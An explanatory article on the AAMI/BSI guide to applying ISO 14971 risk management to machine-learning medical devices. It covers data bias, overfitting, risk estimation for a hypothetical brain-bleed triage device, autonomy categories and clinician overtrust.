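# AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971, the 2023 guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine-learning medical devices

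## What the guide is, who wrote it and how it is organised

AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971 are two editions of the same guide to managing the risks of medical devices that use machine learning (ML). ML software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US nonprofit that develops standards for health technology, published its edition in March 2023. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published the other in May. The guide is a companion to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for all medical devices, and has no process of its own. Manufacturers follow the process in ISO 14971 and use the guide to understand what ML changes.

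### The process in ISO 14971

A mains-powered heating pad that a patient uses at home for back pain can cause harm even though it contains no software. Under the definitions in ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the heat is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. If the thermostat fails while the patient is lying on the pad, that is a hazardous situation, meaning a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The burn that may follow is the harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity.

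Jos van Vroonhoven, convener of the international working group on ISO 14971, divides the risk management process into six steps in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The first is a plan, in which the manufacturer writes down what it will do over the life of the device and, above all, which risks it will accept. ISO 14971 doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, so each manufacturer sets its own criteria, within what regulations and other standards demand. It sets them early, which makes it harder to adjust them later to suit the results.

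Next comes risk assessment, which begins with analysis. The manufacturer documents the intended use of the pad and the misuse that it can reasonably foresee (patients will fall asleep on it). It lists the characteristics that bear on safety, such as the temperature the pad reaches and its contact with skin. From these it works out the hazards and the sequences of events that could lead to hazardous situations, and it estimates the risk of each. Van Vroonhoven mentions an optional way to do the estimate, which splits the probability of harm in two:

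P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the pad overheats under a patient once in 10,000 uses, and one in ten of those events causes a burn. The probability of a burn is then one in 100,000 per use. In the evaluation step, the manufacturer compares that estimate and the severity of the burn with the criteria in the plan.

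If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must control it, and there is an order of preference among the ways to do so:

1. Safe design, which makes the hazardous situation impossible. The pad gets a heating element too weak to burn skin, however long it runs.
2. Protective measures, if a pad that weak would do nothing for back pain. A cut-off switch trips when the pad gets too hot, or an alarm sounds.
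3. Information for safety, such as a warning not to sleep on the pad, or training for its users.

The weak element protects a patient who never opens the leaflet. The warning protects only the patient who reads it and obeys.

After applying the controls, the manufacturer estimates and evaluates the remaining risk, called the residual risk, and checks that the controls have not created new risks. If the residual risk is still too high and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can change the device, restrict its use (for example, by excluding patients with numb skin) or abandon it.

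The fourth step is to judge the overall residual risk, because many small risks, each acceptable, can add up to a large one. The manufacturer then reviews whether it carried out its plan before the device goes on sale. The last step, production and post-production activities, continues for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer must seek out information on how the pad performs, without waiting for complaints, and must reopen the analysis if a new hazard turns up or an old estimate proves wrong. The records of all six steps make up the risk management file, which must let a reader trace every hazard to its controls.

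### From the workshops to the guide

AAMI and BSI began examining how machine learning affects this process at two workshops in the autumn of 2018. They then published a first white paper, BSI and AAMI (2019), with support from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. Two more workshops took place in 2019, in London and in Arlington, Virginia. The London attendees came from the MHRA, two NHS hospital trusts and NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service. Those in Arlington came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American Medical Association and manufacturers such as GE Healthcare, Philips and Johnson & Johnson.

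The workshops fed into AAMI and BSI's *Machine Learning AI in Medical Devices* (2020), which AAMI announced on 5 May of that year. Its primary authors were Rob Turpin of BSI, Emily Hoefer and Joe Lewelling of AAMI, and Pat Baird of Philips. They start from the point that automation in medicine is old. An automatic blood pressure monitor imitates a clinician listening for the pulse, and a portable defibrillator reads heart waveforms and decides whether to deliver a shock. Such devices follow fixed rules, which their makers take from approved clinical research and then validate. ML devices differ from them, on the white paper's account, in three ways:

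- **Learning.** They can assess the results of treatment, in one patient or across a population, and make predictions about how to improve it.
- **Autonomy.** Some of them can change their own processes and outputs without direct clinical oversight or traditional validation.
- **Inexplicability.** Clinicians and patients may be unable to understand why the device produced a given output.

These differences do not apply equally to every ML device. The four authors distinguish locked models, which stay the same after training until somebody changes them, from continuously learning (adaptive) models, which keep changing in use. Autonomy, as they use the term, is a property of adaptive models. A locked model that reads X-rays does not alter itself, but it can be just as opaque as an adaptive one.

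The white paper ends with seven recommendations, the sixth of which is for guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical AI. The guide is designed around the reasoning behind that recommendation, which is that AI brings new hazards and new ways to fail but does not change the activities of risk management.

The introduction to BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), the British edition of the guide, repeats the three differences and adds an example of a new kind of failure. Developers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. The wolf photographs often had snow in the background, and the classifier learned to detect the snow instead of the animals. Such a classifier can score well in tests on similar photographs and still call a husky in a snowy garden a wolf, even though no component has broken. BSI and AAMI explain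 that a manufacturer might miss this kind of failure because risk analysts usually base their hypotheses on clinical knowledge and experience with similar devices, and that experience might be lacking for ML devices.

AAMI set up an Artificial Intelligence Committee to write the guidance, and BSI formed a committee to mirror it. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the AAMI committee's members came from BSI, the FDA and developers of machine learning. A small task force of that committee drafted the guidance, including Baird, the committee's co-chair. He knew the parent standard well. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the US adoption of ISO 14971, lists him in the working group responsible for it.

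Medicine had little experience of ML failures, so the task force reviewed the literature on them in multiple industries, as Baird explained in TechNation, a magazine for people who look after hospital equipment. It also read unpublished drafts from the international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to Baird, many of the failures happened because the development team had data but did not know how people would really use the product. He did not name the industries or say how many cases the task force reviewed, so it is hard to say how broad the review was.

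BSI put a draft out for public comment until 8 August 2021. In BSI's *Consultation on new guidelines for the application of ISO 14971*, Turpin expected the final version late that year, which proved optimistic. AAMI first brought the text out as a consensus report, AAMI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to artificial intelligence* (2022). A consensus report is a quick kind of document that rests on the knowledge of a select group and skips the years of formal process behind a standard. FDA liaisons took part in the work, and the agency later recognised the result. Baird, in TechNation, defended the shortcut on the ground that AI was moving too fast to wait, and conceded that a consensus report "doesn't have all of the details that a standard or TIR has". (A TIR, or technical information report, is AAMI's more formal type of guidance.)

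The TIR that followed did not supply the missing details. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) describes how drafting panels from AAMI and BSI agreed on a common text. In substance, it was the text of the consensus report. "The technical content is the same," said Hae Choe, AAMI's director of standards, in an AAMI press release (2023). The guide did gain a more authoritative label and a British readership. The AAMI and BSI editions differ only in minor points of spelling and formatting.

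AAMI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* is dated 14 March 2023, and the British edition took effect on 31 May. The committees responsible for the text are AAMI's Artificial Intelligence Committee, which also voted on it, and BSI's subcommittee CH/210/4, Risk analysis for Medical Devices. Neither foreword in the British edition names an individual, but Baird, Turpin, Lewelling and Choe are known to be connected with the work because they spoke or wrote about it publicly.

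### How the text is organised

Clauses 4 to 10 of the guide have the same titles, in the same order, as those in ISO 14971, so anyone who knows the standard can find their way around. Baird told TechNation that the task force wanted this, and that it modelled the guide on the section on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) in ISO/TR 24971, the general handbook to the standard. The contents page of the British edition shows how long each part is.

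| Part | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 1–3 | Scope, references, terms | 2–3 |
| Clause 4 | General requirements: responsibilities, competence, plan, file | 4–5 |
| Clauses 5.1–5.2 | Analysis process, intended use and foreseeable misuse | 5–6 |
| Clause 5.3 | Characteristics related to safety | 6–12 |
| Clauses 5.4–5.5 | Hazards and hazardous situations, risk estimation | 12–13 |
| Clause 6 | Risk evaluation | 13 |
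| Clauses 7–8 | Risk control, overall residual risk | 14 |
| Clauses 9–10 | Review, production and post-production | 15 |
| Annexes A–D | Process overview, examples, personnel, autonomous systems | 16–22 |

The guide concentrates on helping manufacturers notice hazards and relies on ISO 14971 for most of what comes after. Clause 5.3, which covers the ML hazards, fills about six of some fifteen pages of main text, while in ISO 14971 the same clause shares a single page with two others. Risk control and overall residual risk together take up one page of the guide. Clause 10, on what happens after release, shares at most a page with clause 9, which is very little for a technology whose first distinguishing feature, according to the white paper, is that it learns.

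Annex A gives an overview of the ISO 14971 process. Annex B has three tables, which match three tables of examples in the standard. The first lists ML-related hazards, the second lists events and circumstances, and the third traces whole chains from a hazard through a hazardous situation to harm, with possible risk controls. Annex C covers the qualifications of personnel, which the task force stressed because some teams had data but no knowledge. Annex D suggests how to adapt the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's categories for medical software to autonomous systems.

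The guide covers risks from machine learning, concentrating on those that are unique to it or that it makes worse. BSI and AAMI acknowledge that decision trees and genetic algorithms can also support AI, but they limit the guide to machine learning, which they consider more complicated and opaque. To prevent confusion, they say they will write "ML" instead of "AI" after the introduction, though "AI" appears again in the scope clause. The guide applies to the whole life of a device, from design to use.

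### Its standing, and what one can read for free

The guide adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and leaves its process unchanged. ISO 14971 uses "shall" for what a manufacturer must do to comply, while the guide uses "should" for its recommendations. BSI tells readers not to quote the guide as a specification or a code of practice. A manufacturer can conform to ISO 14971 without using the guide, and following the guide exactly does not prove conformity.

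AAMI classes the guide as a technical information report (TIR). According to the notice in an older TIR, *Design of training and instructional materials for medical devices* (2013), such reports are voluntary and may include differing views on technical issues. About five years after publication, AAMI asks a committee whether the document is still useful, which for this guide would be around 2028. A TIR must still pass a ballot in which at least two thirds of the committee take part and two thirds of the votes are in favour, according to AAMI's *Development of consensus standards and TIRs*. AAMI's Standards Board then checks that the committee followed procedure. AAMI does not put TIRs out for public review, so BSI's 2021 consultation was the public's only formal chance to comment.

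The full text has to be bought. AAMI's edition runs to 33 pages, and the German bookseller DIN Media sells the PDF for 274.40 euros. The free preview of the British edition contains the list of contents, both forewords, the introduction and the scope, and ends in clause 2, so anyone can read about the guide's history, structure and formal standing. The guide's advice is in clauses 4 to 10 and the annexes. For that, people who have not bought a copy depend on public statements by its authors, published summaries, and drafts of ISO/TS 24971-2, the international specification that drew on the guide. The abstract of one such draft, in DIN's *Medical devices*, repeats the guide's scope almost word for word. The drafts are therefore useful evidence of what the guide says, but ISO's committee was free to rewrite whatever it took over, so a sentence in a draft may not appear in the guide.

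## Planning the work and analysing risks from data, bias and overfitting

### The team and the plan

A manufacturer following the guide needs a competent team before it analyses risks. Clause 4.3 covers personnel competence, and the one-page Annex C suggests qualifications. Baird told TechNation that teams with data but little knowledge had failed because their "logical assumptions regarding the use of their product" were wrong.

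Hospital records can easily mislead such a team. A blood test result may be missing because the laboratory lost the sample, or because the doctor thought the patient looked too well to need the test. A nurse on the ward could warn a data scientist that filling every gap with the average result discards the doctor's judgement.

The Saudi medical device regulator (SFDA) gives related advice in its free *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)* (2022). The risk management chapter credits the consensus report from which AAMI and BSI developed the guide. It puts data scientists on the cross-functional team that manages risk, because the algorithm will make errors and staff will need training to deal with them. The final draft of the ISO specification, which went to a vote in February 2026, is more detailed and recommends a team that includes people who know good machine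 learning practice, computing platforms and their security, algorithm testing, software validation, usability engineering and the clinical workflow. The team should also know what the data "actually mean in clinical practice", knowledge that Baird found missing.

The team then writes the risk management plan. Under SFDA's chapter, the plan covers the usual contents and also sets out what will trigger a model update, how the manufacturer will manage the risks of the update itself and how it will return to an earlier version.

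### Questions about use and misuse

Suppose the manufacturer is developing a device that checks head scans for bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. Such devices are common. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, counted 26 AI triage products among the radiology devices that the FDA had cleared over three years, and 69% of them analysed head scans of patients with acute brain injury.

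Risk analysis begins with the intended use, and the guide supplies questions for it. Two lists of such questions are public. One is in Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), a summary of the guide by a firm that sells quality software to device makers, and the other is in SFDA's chapter. For the triage device, the main questions and answers might be:

- **How much does the output influence the user?** It changes the order of the queue, but the radiologist still reads every scan.
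- **How serious is the condition, and how urgent is the information?** Bleeding in the brain can kill within hours.
- **Can the user detect an error?** Yes, but late. The radiologist finds the missed bleed when the scan reaches the top of the queue.
- **Is there a way to do the same job without ML?** The hospital can go back to reading scans in order of arrival.
- **Does the device act on its own or learn over time?** It does neither, which spares the manufacturer a further set of risks.

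SFDA's list also includes a question about contra-indications. If the training and test data included no children, the manufacturer may have to exclude children from the intended use, even if nothing suggests that the device fails on them.

Identifying foreseeable misuse takes more imagination. On a busy night, a radiologist might assume that every unflagged scan is normal and leave it for the morning. The official indications for triage devices are meant to rule this out, and Hill quotes phrases such as "not intended to be used as a primary diagnostic device". The manufacturer still has to assume that some users will do it.

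Devices for home use are harder to analyse. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, a scoping review from 2026, notes that manufacturers can struggle to establish who will use the device and where. The same fault can also be worse for some users than others. A failing insulin pump is more dangerous for a newly diagnosed patient with poorly controlled diabetes than for an experienced one whose blood sugar is stable.

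### Faults in the data

Clause 5.3 then turns to the characteristics of the device that affect safety, starting with data management. Greenlight Guru picks out six faults from a long section. In the triage device, they might take these forms:

| Fault | Invented example | Effect on the device | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | A clerk's error labels some bleeds "normal" | It learns to pass over similar bleeds | Check a sample of labels against patient records |
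| Incomplete data | The archive lacks patients who moved to a specialist hospital, often the sickest | It has seen few large bleeds | Trace the missing patients, or narrow the intended use |
| Inconsistent data | One hospital labels old, healed bleeds as positive and another does not | Its alerts are erratic | Write one labelling rule for all sites |
| Subjective data | The label is one radiologist's opinion of a faint shadow | It copies that reader's habits | Use several readers, or confirm with a later scan |
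| Atypical data | The scans come from a research study in which patients lay still | It does badly on blurred emergency scans | Collect data under the conditions of use |
| Mishandled outliers | A developer deletes scans that show metal clips | It fails on patients who have had brain surgery | Ask a clinician whether an outlier is an error or a rare patient |

These faults are easy to miss because none of them stops the training software from running. SFDA's chapter recommends checking throughout the life of the data that they are complete, correct, consistent and the most representative available at the time. It also warns of data scattered across different formats.

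### Kinds of bias

ISO's final draft defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", where treatment includes perception, representation, prediction and decision. The definition is neutral, so a device that uses different thresholds for infants and adults is biased in this sense, even though it probably should treat them differently. Bias becomes a risk when it makes the device less safe or less effective for some patients.

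Bias is more prominent in the 2023 guide than in the earlier consensus report. The report had a part on bias, but its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, does not mention bias among the risks that ML creates or increases. The guide's scope includes both bias and health inequity.

Greenlight Guru names seven kinds of bias from the guide but does not define them. Some of the terms usually refer to bias in the data, and others to bias in the people who handle it.

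**Selection bias** arises when the patients in the data differ systematically from those the device will serve. In *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage*, Schmitt (2024) quotes van Vroonhoven's examples of models trained only on men, which may make wrong predictions for women, and hospitals that collect data only from the elderly or from one region. He said developers are usually unaware of the selection. Large public datasets have this problem too. Hill points out that participants in UK Biobank, a research database, are older, more often female and less often from deprived areas than non-participants.

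The control is to compare the data with the intended population, but populations differ in many ways. In its slides, the international forum of device regulators (IMDRF, 2022) limits this comparison to variables that could affect the algorithm's performance, and recommends matching the effort to the risk each bias poses. For an algorithm that reads scans, the make of the scanner may matter more than the patient's income.

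**Non-normality** means that the data do not follow the bell curve that many statistical methods assume. Suppose software flags a blood marker when it is more than two standard deviations above the average. If a few very ill patients have extremely high values, they raise both the average and the standard deviation, and a moderately ill patient's value falls below the threshold. Plotting the data usually reveals the problem, and a threshold based on percentiles can solve it.

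A **proxy variable** stands in for something that the developer cannot measure directly. Past spending on healthcare, for example, can understate need, because people who could not afford a doctor spent little. A model that uses spending as a proxy will rate these people as healthy, and they may not get the extra care they need. The developer should check the proxy against a direct measure of health in at least a sample of patients.

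A **confounding variable** is linked to both the input and the outcome, and creates a misleading association between them. Snow was the confounding variable in the classifier of wolves and huskies. If hospital staff scan the sickest patients on one machine, a model can learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Developers can look for such shortcuts by masking parts of the image or by testing the model at a hospital that uses its machines differently.

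The other three kinds of bias start with people. **Implicit bias** is an assumption someone makes without noticing. A doctor who thinks of heart attacks as a male disease may record a woman's chest pain as anxiety, and the model will learn to do the same. Labels based on a laboratory result avoid this. **Group attribution bias** is the habit of judging a whole group by a few members. A developer who watches two elderly patients struggle with an app may decide that old people will not use it and leave them out of the tests. Recruiting more elderly patients would test that belief.

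**Experimenter's bias** leads developers to keep adjusting a model, or the test, until the result matches what they expected. The remedy in ISO's final draft is to set the device's acceptance criteria during concept development. Developers who set them after seeing the test results could choose criteria that the model already meets.

The seven names do not cover every way a device can treat people unfairly. *Preventing Bias and Inequities* (2022), from Duke-Margolis, a health policy centre at Duke University, also includes how the problem and the user's next steps are framed. For example, a clinic that uses a model to predict which patients will miss an appointment can double-book their slots or offer them transport. Double-booking makes care worse for people who already struggle to reach it, even though the model is the same in both cases. Baird told Schmitt that he still debates whether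 an incomplete list like this is better than none.

### Storage, security and privacy

The data behind an ML device are an attractive target for attackers. Greenlight Guru quotes the guide as saying that ordinary security techniques mostly still apply, but that the opacity of ML can make a breach hard to detect. For instance, if an attacker alters some of the training labels, the device will still produce plausible answers. Manufacturers therefore have to monitor the device's performance as well as its network.

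Protecting privacy can create risks. Hill's table of the guide's hazards includes bias due to privacy and the inability to contact a patient. If patients from one community refuse consent more often than others, the data will under-represent them. If a developer removes all names and then notices an untreated tumour in a training scan, nobody can warn the patient.

The guide's privacy measures include synthetic data, which imitate patient data but do not belong to any real patient. Synthetic data do not correct bias, and Hill warns that generating extra data from a skewed dataset risks amplifying the skew.

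### Overfitting, and why a test can miss it

Hill's table puts overfitting and underfitting under data quality. The definitions come from ISO's final draft. An overfitted model "fits the training data too precisely and fails to generalize on new data". It may have learned from inessential details or noise, or it may be too complex for the amount of data. An underfitted model does not fit the training data closely enough and makes wrong predictions on new data. Its developers may have chosen poor features, stopped training too early or used too simple a model.

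To tell them apart, developers measure the model's errors on the training data and again on separate test data. Three invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Error on training data | Error on test data | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | Overfitting: the model has memorised its training scans |
| 14% | 15% | Underfitting: the model does badly everywhere |
| 4% | 5% | A good fit, as far as this test can tell |

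The last row can be wrong. Suppose that nearly all the scans with bleeding come from a trauma centre whose machine prints a small mark in the corner, and that the model has learned to detect the mark. If the developers put 80% of the archive into training and 20% into testing, the mark appears in both parts. The model scores well on both, with only a small gap between the training and test errors, but the device misses bleeds at a hospital whose machine prints no mark. Comparing the two errors can show that a model has memorised details peculiar to the training data, but it can't reveal a shortcut that also works on the test data.

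The definition of test data in ISO's final draft does not prevent this, because it only requires test data to be disjoint from training data, meaning that no item is in both. The trauma centre's archive meets that requirement. A principle that the US, British and Canadian regulators published jointly in 2021 is stricter, since it calls for training data to be independent of test data. Hill explains the difference using cross-validation, a popular method in which developers divide one dataset into equal parts and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. In each round, the training and test scans are different but come from the same source.

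Hill cites evidence that the source of the data matters, from a systematic review by Borchert and colleagues of AI for diagnosing and predicting brain diseases such as Alzheimer's. The developers of 71% of the algorithms had relied on a single research dataset, ADNI. Studies that tested on independent data reported much lower accuracy than those that used cross-validation, particularly when the patients came from the general community. Testing at other hospitals, or on scans from a later period, is therefore the obvious control for a confounder that nobody has spotted.

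### From hazard to harm in Annex B

All these faults reach the patient through a chain of events, and each row of Table B.3 in the guide traces one such chain from a hazard to possible controls. An invented row for the triage device, whose training data include few scans from one type of machine, could read:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrong output: the device does not flag a scan that shows bleeding |
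| Sequence of events | The model learns little about scans from the rare machine; a hospital that owns one installs the device; a patient with a bleed has a scan there |
| Hazardous situation | The scan waits in the ordinary queue while the patient bleeds |
| Harm | Brain damage from late treatment |
| Possible controls | Add scans from the rare machine to the training data; make the device refuse such scans; warn hospitals in the instructions |

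The controls follow the order of preference in ISO 14971, with the warning last. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the matching table in the ISO specification has 15 rows and is much fuller than the guide's.

A row like this shows how harm could happen, and the manufacturer must then estimate how often. Suppose 10,000 patients a year have one scan each, and 2% of them have a bleed. Suppose also that the device's sensitivity (the share of bleeds it catches) is 95% on common machines and 70% on the rare one, and that one in ten missed bleeds causes harm.

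| | Common machines | Rare machine | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with a bleed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Missed bleeds | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Expected cases of harm | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Yearly risk per patient | 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

In ISO 14971 terms, P1 for the rare machine, the probability that a patient has a bleed and the device misses it, is 12 in 2,000. P2 is one in ten, and multiplying the two gives 6 in 10,000.

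Suppose the manufacturer's plan sets a limit of 3 in 10,000 for this harm. The device meets this limit on average but fails badly for patients on the rare machine, who make up a fifth of the total and suffer 60% of the misses. To meet the limit for these patients, the manufacturer would have to raise sensitivity on that machine to 85%.

Manufacturers set their own criteria under ISO 14971, so they decide whether the limit applies to the average or to each group, and which groups to consider. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends collecting evidence on whether a device provides similar benefits to groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. That is worth doing, but a manufacturer that checked only those groups could easily overlook the rare machine.

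Small samples are another difficulty. A test on 500 consecutive patients would include about ten with a bleed, only two of them from the rare machine, far too few to measure sensitivity. Even if the device caught 28 of 40 bleeds from that machine, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The manufacturer must decide how many patients are enough. NSF observes that even the newer ISO specification mentions sample size without developing a method for it.

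Sometimes manufacturers have no usable probability of harm, for instance when a hospital buys a machine that did not exist when the developers collected their data. SFDA's chapter notes that this is common with ML and recommends estimating the risk from the severity of the possible harm alone. For the triage device, that means rating the risk by the severity of brain damage, however rare that harm is. This gives manufacturers a good reason to collect data on small groups.

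The manufacturer also has to weigh missed bleeds against false alarms, which push other patients' scans down the queue. Suppose model A misses 20 bleeds and raises 300 false alarms, while model B misses 10 and raises 600. Model A makes about half as many errors in total. If a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, A's total harm is 20 × 50 + 300 = 1,300 and B's is 10 × 50 + 600 = 1,100, so B is safer. If a miss does only as much harm as 10 false alarms, the totals are 500 for A and 700 for B, so A is safer.

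Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, found that most of a sample of 30 recent papers on medical classifiers ignored such weights. In their own calculations, a tenfold change in the relative weight of the two errors raised the overall risk by as much as 196%. They criticise the guide for giving no specific guidance on taking risks into account when evaluating a model, although it describes the additional risks of ML.

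## Controlling risks from autonomy, overtrust and continued learning, and monitoring after release

### Autonomy and the grid in Annex D

The triage device only reorders the radiologist's queue. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a version that signs off unflagged scans as normal, so that no radiologist reads them. The model and its error rate are the same, but a missed bleed that would wait a few hours with the first version goes undiscovered with the second until the patient gets worse. Annex D deals with such differences in autonomy.

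The annex starts from a grid in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), which covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. The rows describe the patient's condition. In a critical condition, accurate or prompt action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. In a serious one, accuracy still matters a great deal, but there is usually time to notice a mistake. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and needs only minor treatment. The columns describe how significant the software's output is to medical decisions. The software can treat or diagnose, drive clinical management (for example, by triage or by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis), or only inform it, with no action expected soon. Each combination of row and column is assigned a category, from I (the least impact on patients) to IV (the greatest).

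| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The triage device belongs in category III, because bleeding in the brain is critical and triage counts as driving management. One of IMDRF's examples, software that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat, is in category II, because IMDRF treats the condition as serious but rarely urgent.

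The intended use decides the category, whatever the technology. IMDRF assigns category IV to software that distinguishes two types of stroke so that doctors can choose a treatment, though it may analyse the same scans as the triage device. A manufacturer can therefore lower the category by claiming less for its product, but the lower category is justified only if users keep to the claimed use. For example, a radiologist who leaves every unflagged scan until morning is using a category III device as if it were in category IV.

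IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, so a home version of the heartbeat software would move up to category III. This rule seems to conflict with another IMDRF example, which puts an insulin-dose calculator for diabetic patients in category II, unless the example assumes that a doctor or nurse is supporting the patient.

The IMDRF grid fits autonomous systems poorly because IMDRF excluded software that drives or controls a hardware device, such as the software in an insulin pump that sets its own dose. Table D.2 of the guide gives a "possible adaptation" of the categories to autonomous systems. The table is in the paid text, but Greenlight Guru summarises the reasoning, which is that the level of autonomy affects the risk, so devices with a degree of autonomy need specific controls. A manufacturer could apply this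 by asking whether a clinician examines the evidence before the output affects the patient, can only veto the output, or has no role. The version that signs off scans would then rise to category IV.

"Autonomy" has two meanings in this literature, and they call for different controls. Like the white paper, BSI and AAMI use the word for devices that change themselves as they learn. In ISO's final draft, an autonomous device can generate treatment options, choose one and carry it out with little or no action by the user. A locked model, which does not learn after release, can do this too. The version that signs off scans is autonomous in ISO's sense even if it is locked.

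### Overtrust, and whether human review works

Leaving the decision to a clinician makes a device safer only if the clinician really decides. Overtrust means relying on a device more than its performance justifies, and Greenlight Guru lists four causes from the guide. A radiologist may have watched the triage device get a hundred scans right and concluded that it doesn't fail. Another may delegate to the device because they think a miss is unlikely or harmless. A third may have sixty scans waiting and no time to double-check. A first-year resident may trust the device over their own judgment.

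Overtrust shows up in decisions as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It leads users to act on a wrong output (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error), which is the dangerous kind for the triage device.

Some evidence supports each route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. People corrected fewer of its mistakes if they viewed AI more favourably or if correcting took extra effort. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of underestimated risk. Many of the nine radiologists in the study assumed that commercial software had been tuned to catch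 nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with AI. In about 7% of cases, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

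Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested both automation bias and a popular remedy, having the AI withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each one nine cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 real patients. The clinicians decided whether each patient needed antibiotics, diuretics, steroids or some combination. They assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while 134 saw a version that hid the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

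The results below are for the predictions that the second version hid, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the overtreatment but did not reduce the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient doesn't have it, even though everyone in that group had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before rarely made this mistake, but they were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

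The experiment has weaknesses. It was an online survey, half of the AI-assisted cases contained a prediction marked as harmful, and every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain part of the fall from 62%. On the other hand, the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a real device would have to estimate which of its outputs were wrong. The finding matters for the triage device because one possible control was to make it reject scans from the rare scanner. The manufacturer would have to test what radiologists do with a rejected scan before counting rejection as a control.

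Evidence from imaging supports this. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers that Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at these cases less often and for less time. False alarms did much less harm, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This is a concern for a triage device whose worst errors are missed findings that trigger no alert.

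Experience only partly protects against overtrust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI cut accuracy from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

These findings don't mean that clinicians do worse with AI overall. In Kim and colleagues' study, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% with AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI instead of a human. How well people check a machine seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so a manufacturer can't use a figure from someone else's study.

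To see how much depends on that figure, suppose the maker of the triage device adds a control in which a radiologist glances at every unflagged scan soon after it arrives. The device misses 20 bleeds a year, 12 of them on the rare machine.

| | No early look | Reader catches 60% | Overtrusting reader catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds left, all patients | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Missed bleeds left, rare machine | 12 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
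| Yearly risk of harm per patient, rare machine | 6 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 | 4.2 in 10,000 |

The manufacturer's plan set a limit of 3 in 10,000. The device meets this limit with the attentive reader, even on the rare machine, but fails it with the overtrusting reader. Human review therefore counts as a control only to the extent that tests show it works with the intended users and the device switched on. FDA's draft guidance recommends such tests of the "human-device team" for devices that support a clinician's decision. The test set needs plenty of scans that the device gets wrong, because an overtrusting reader performs very well on scans that the device gets right.

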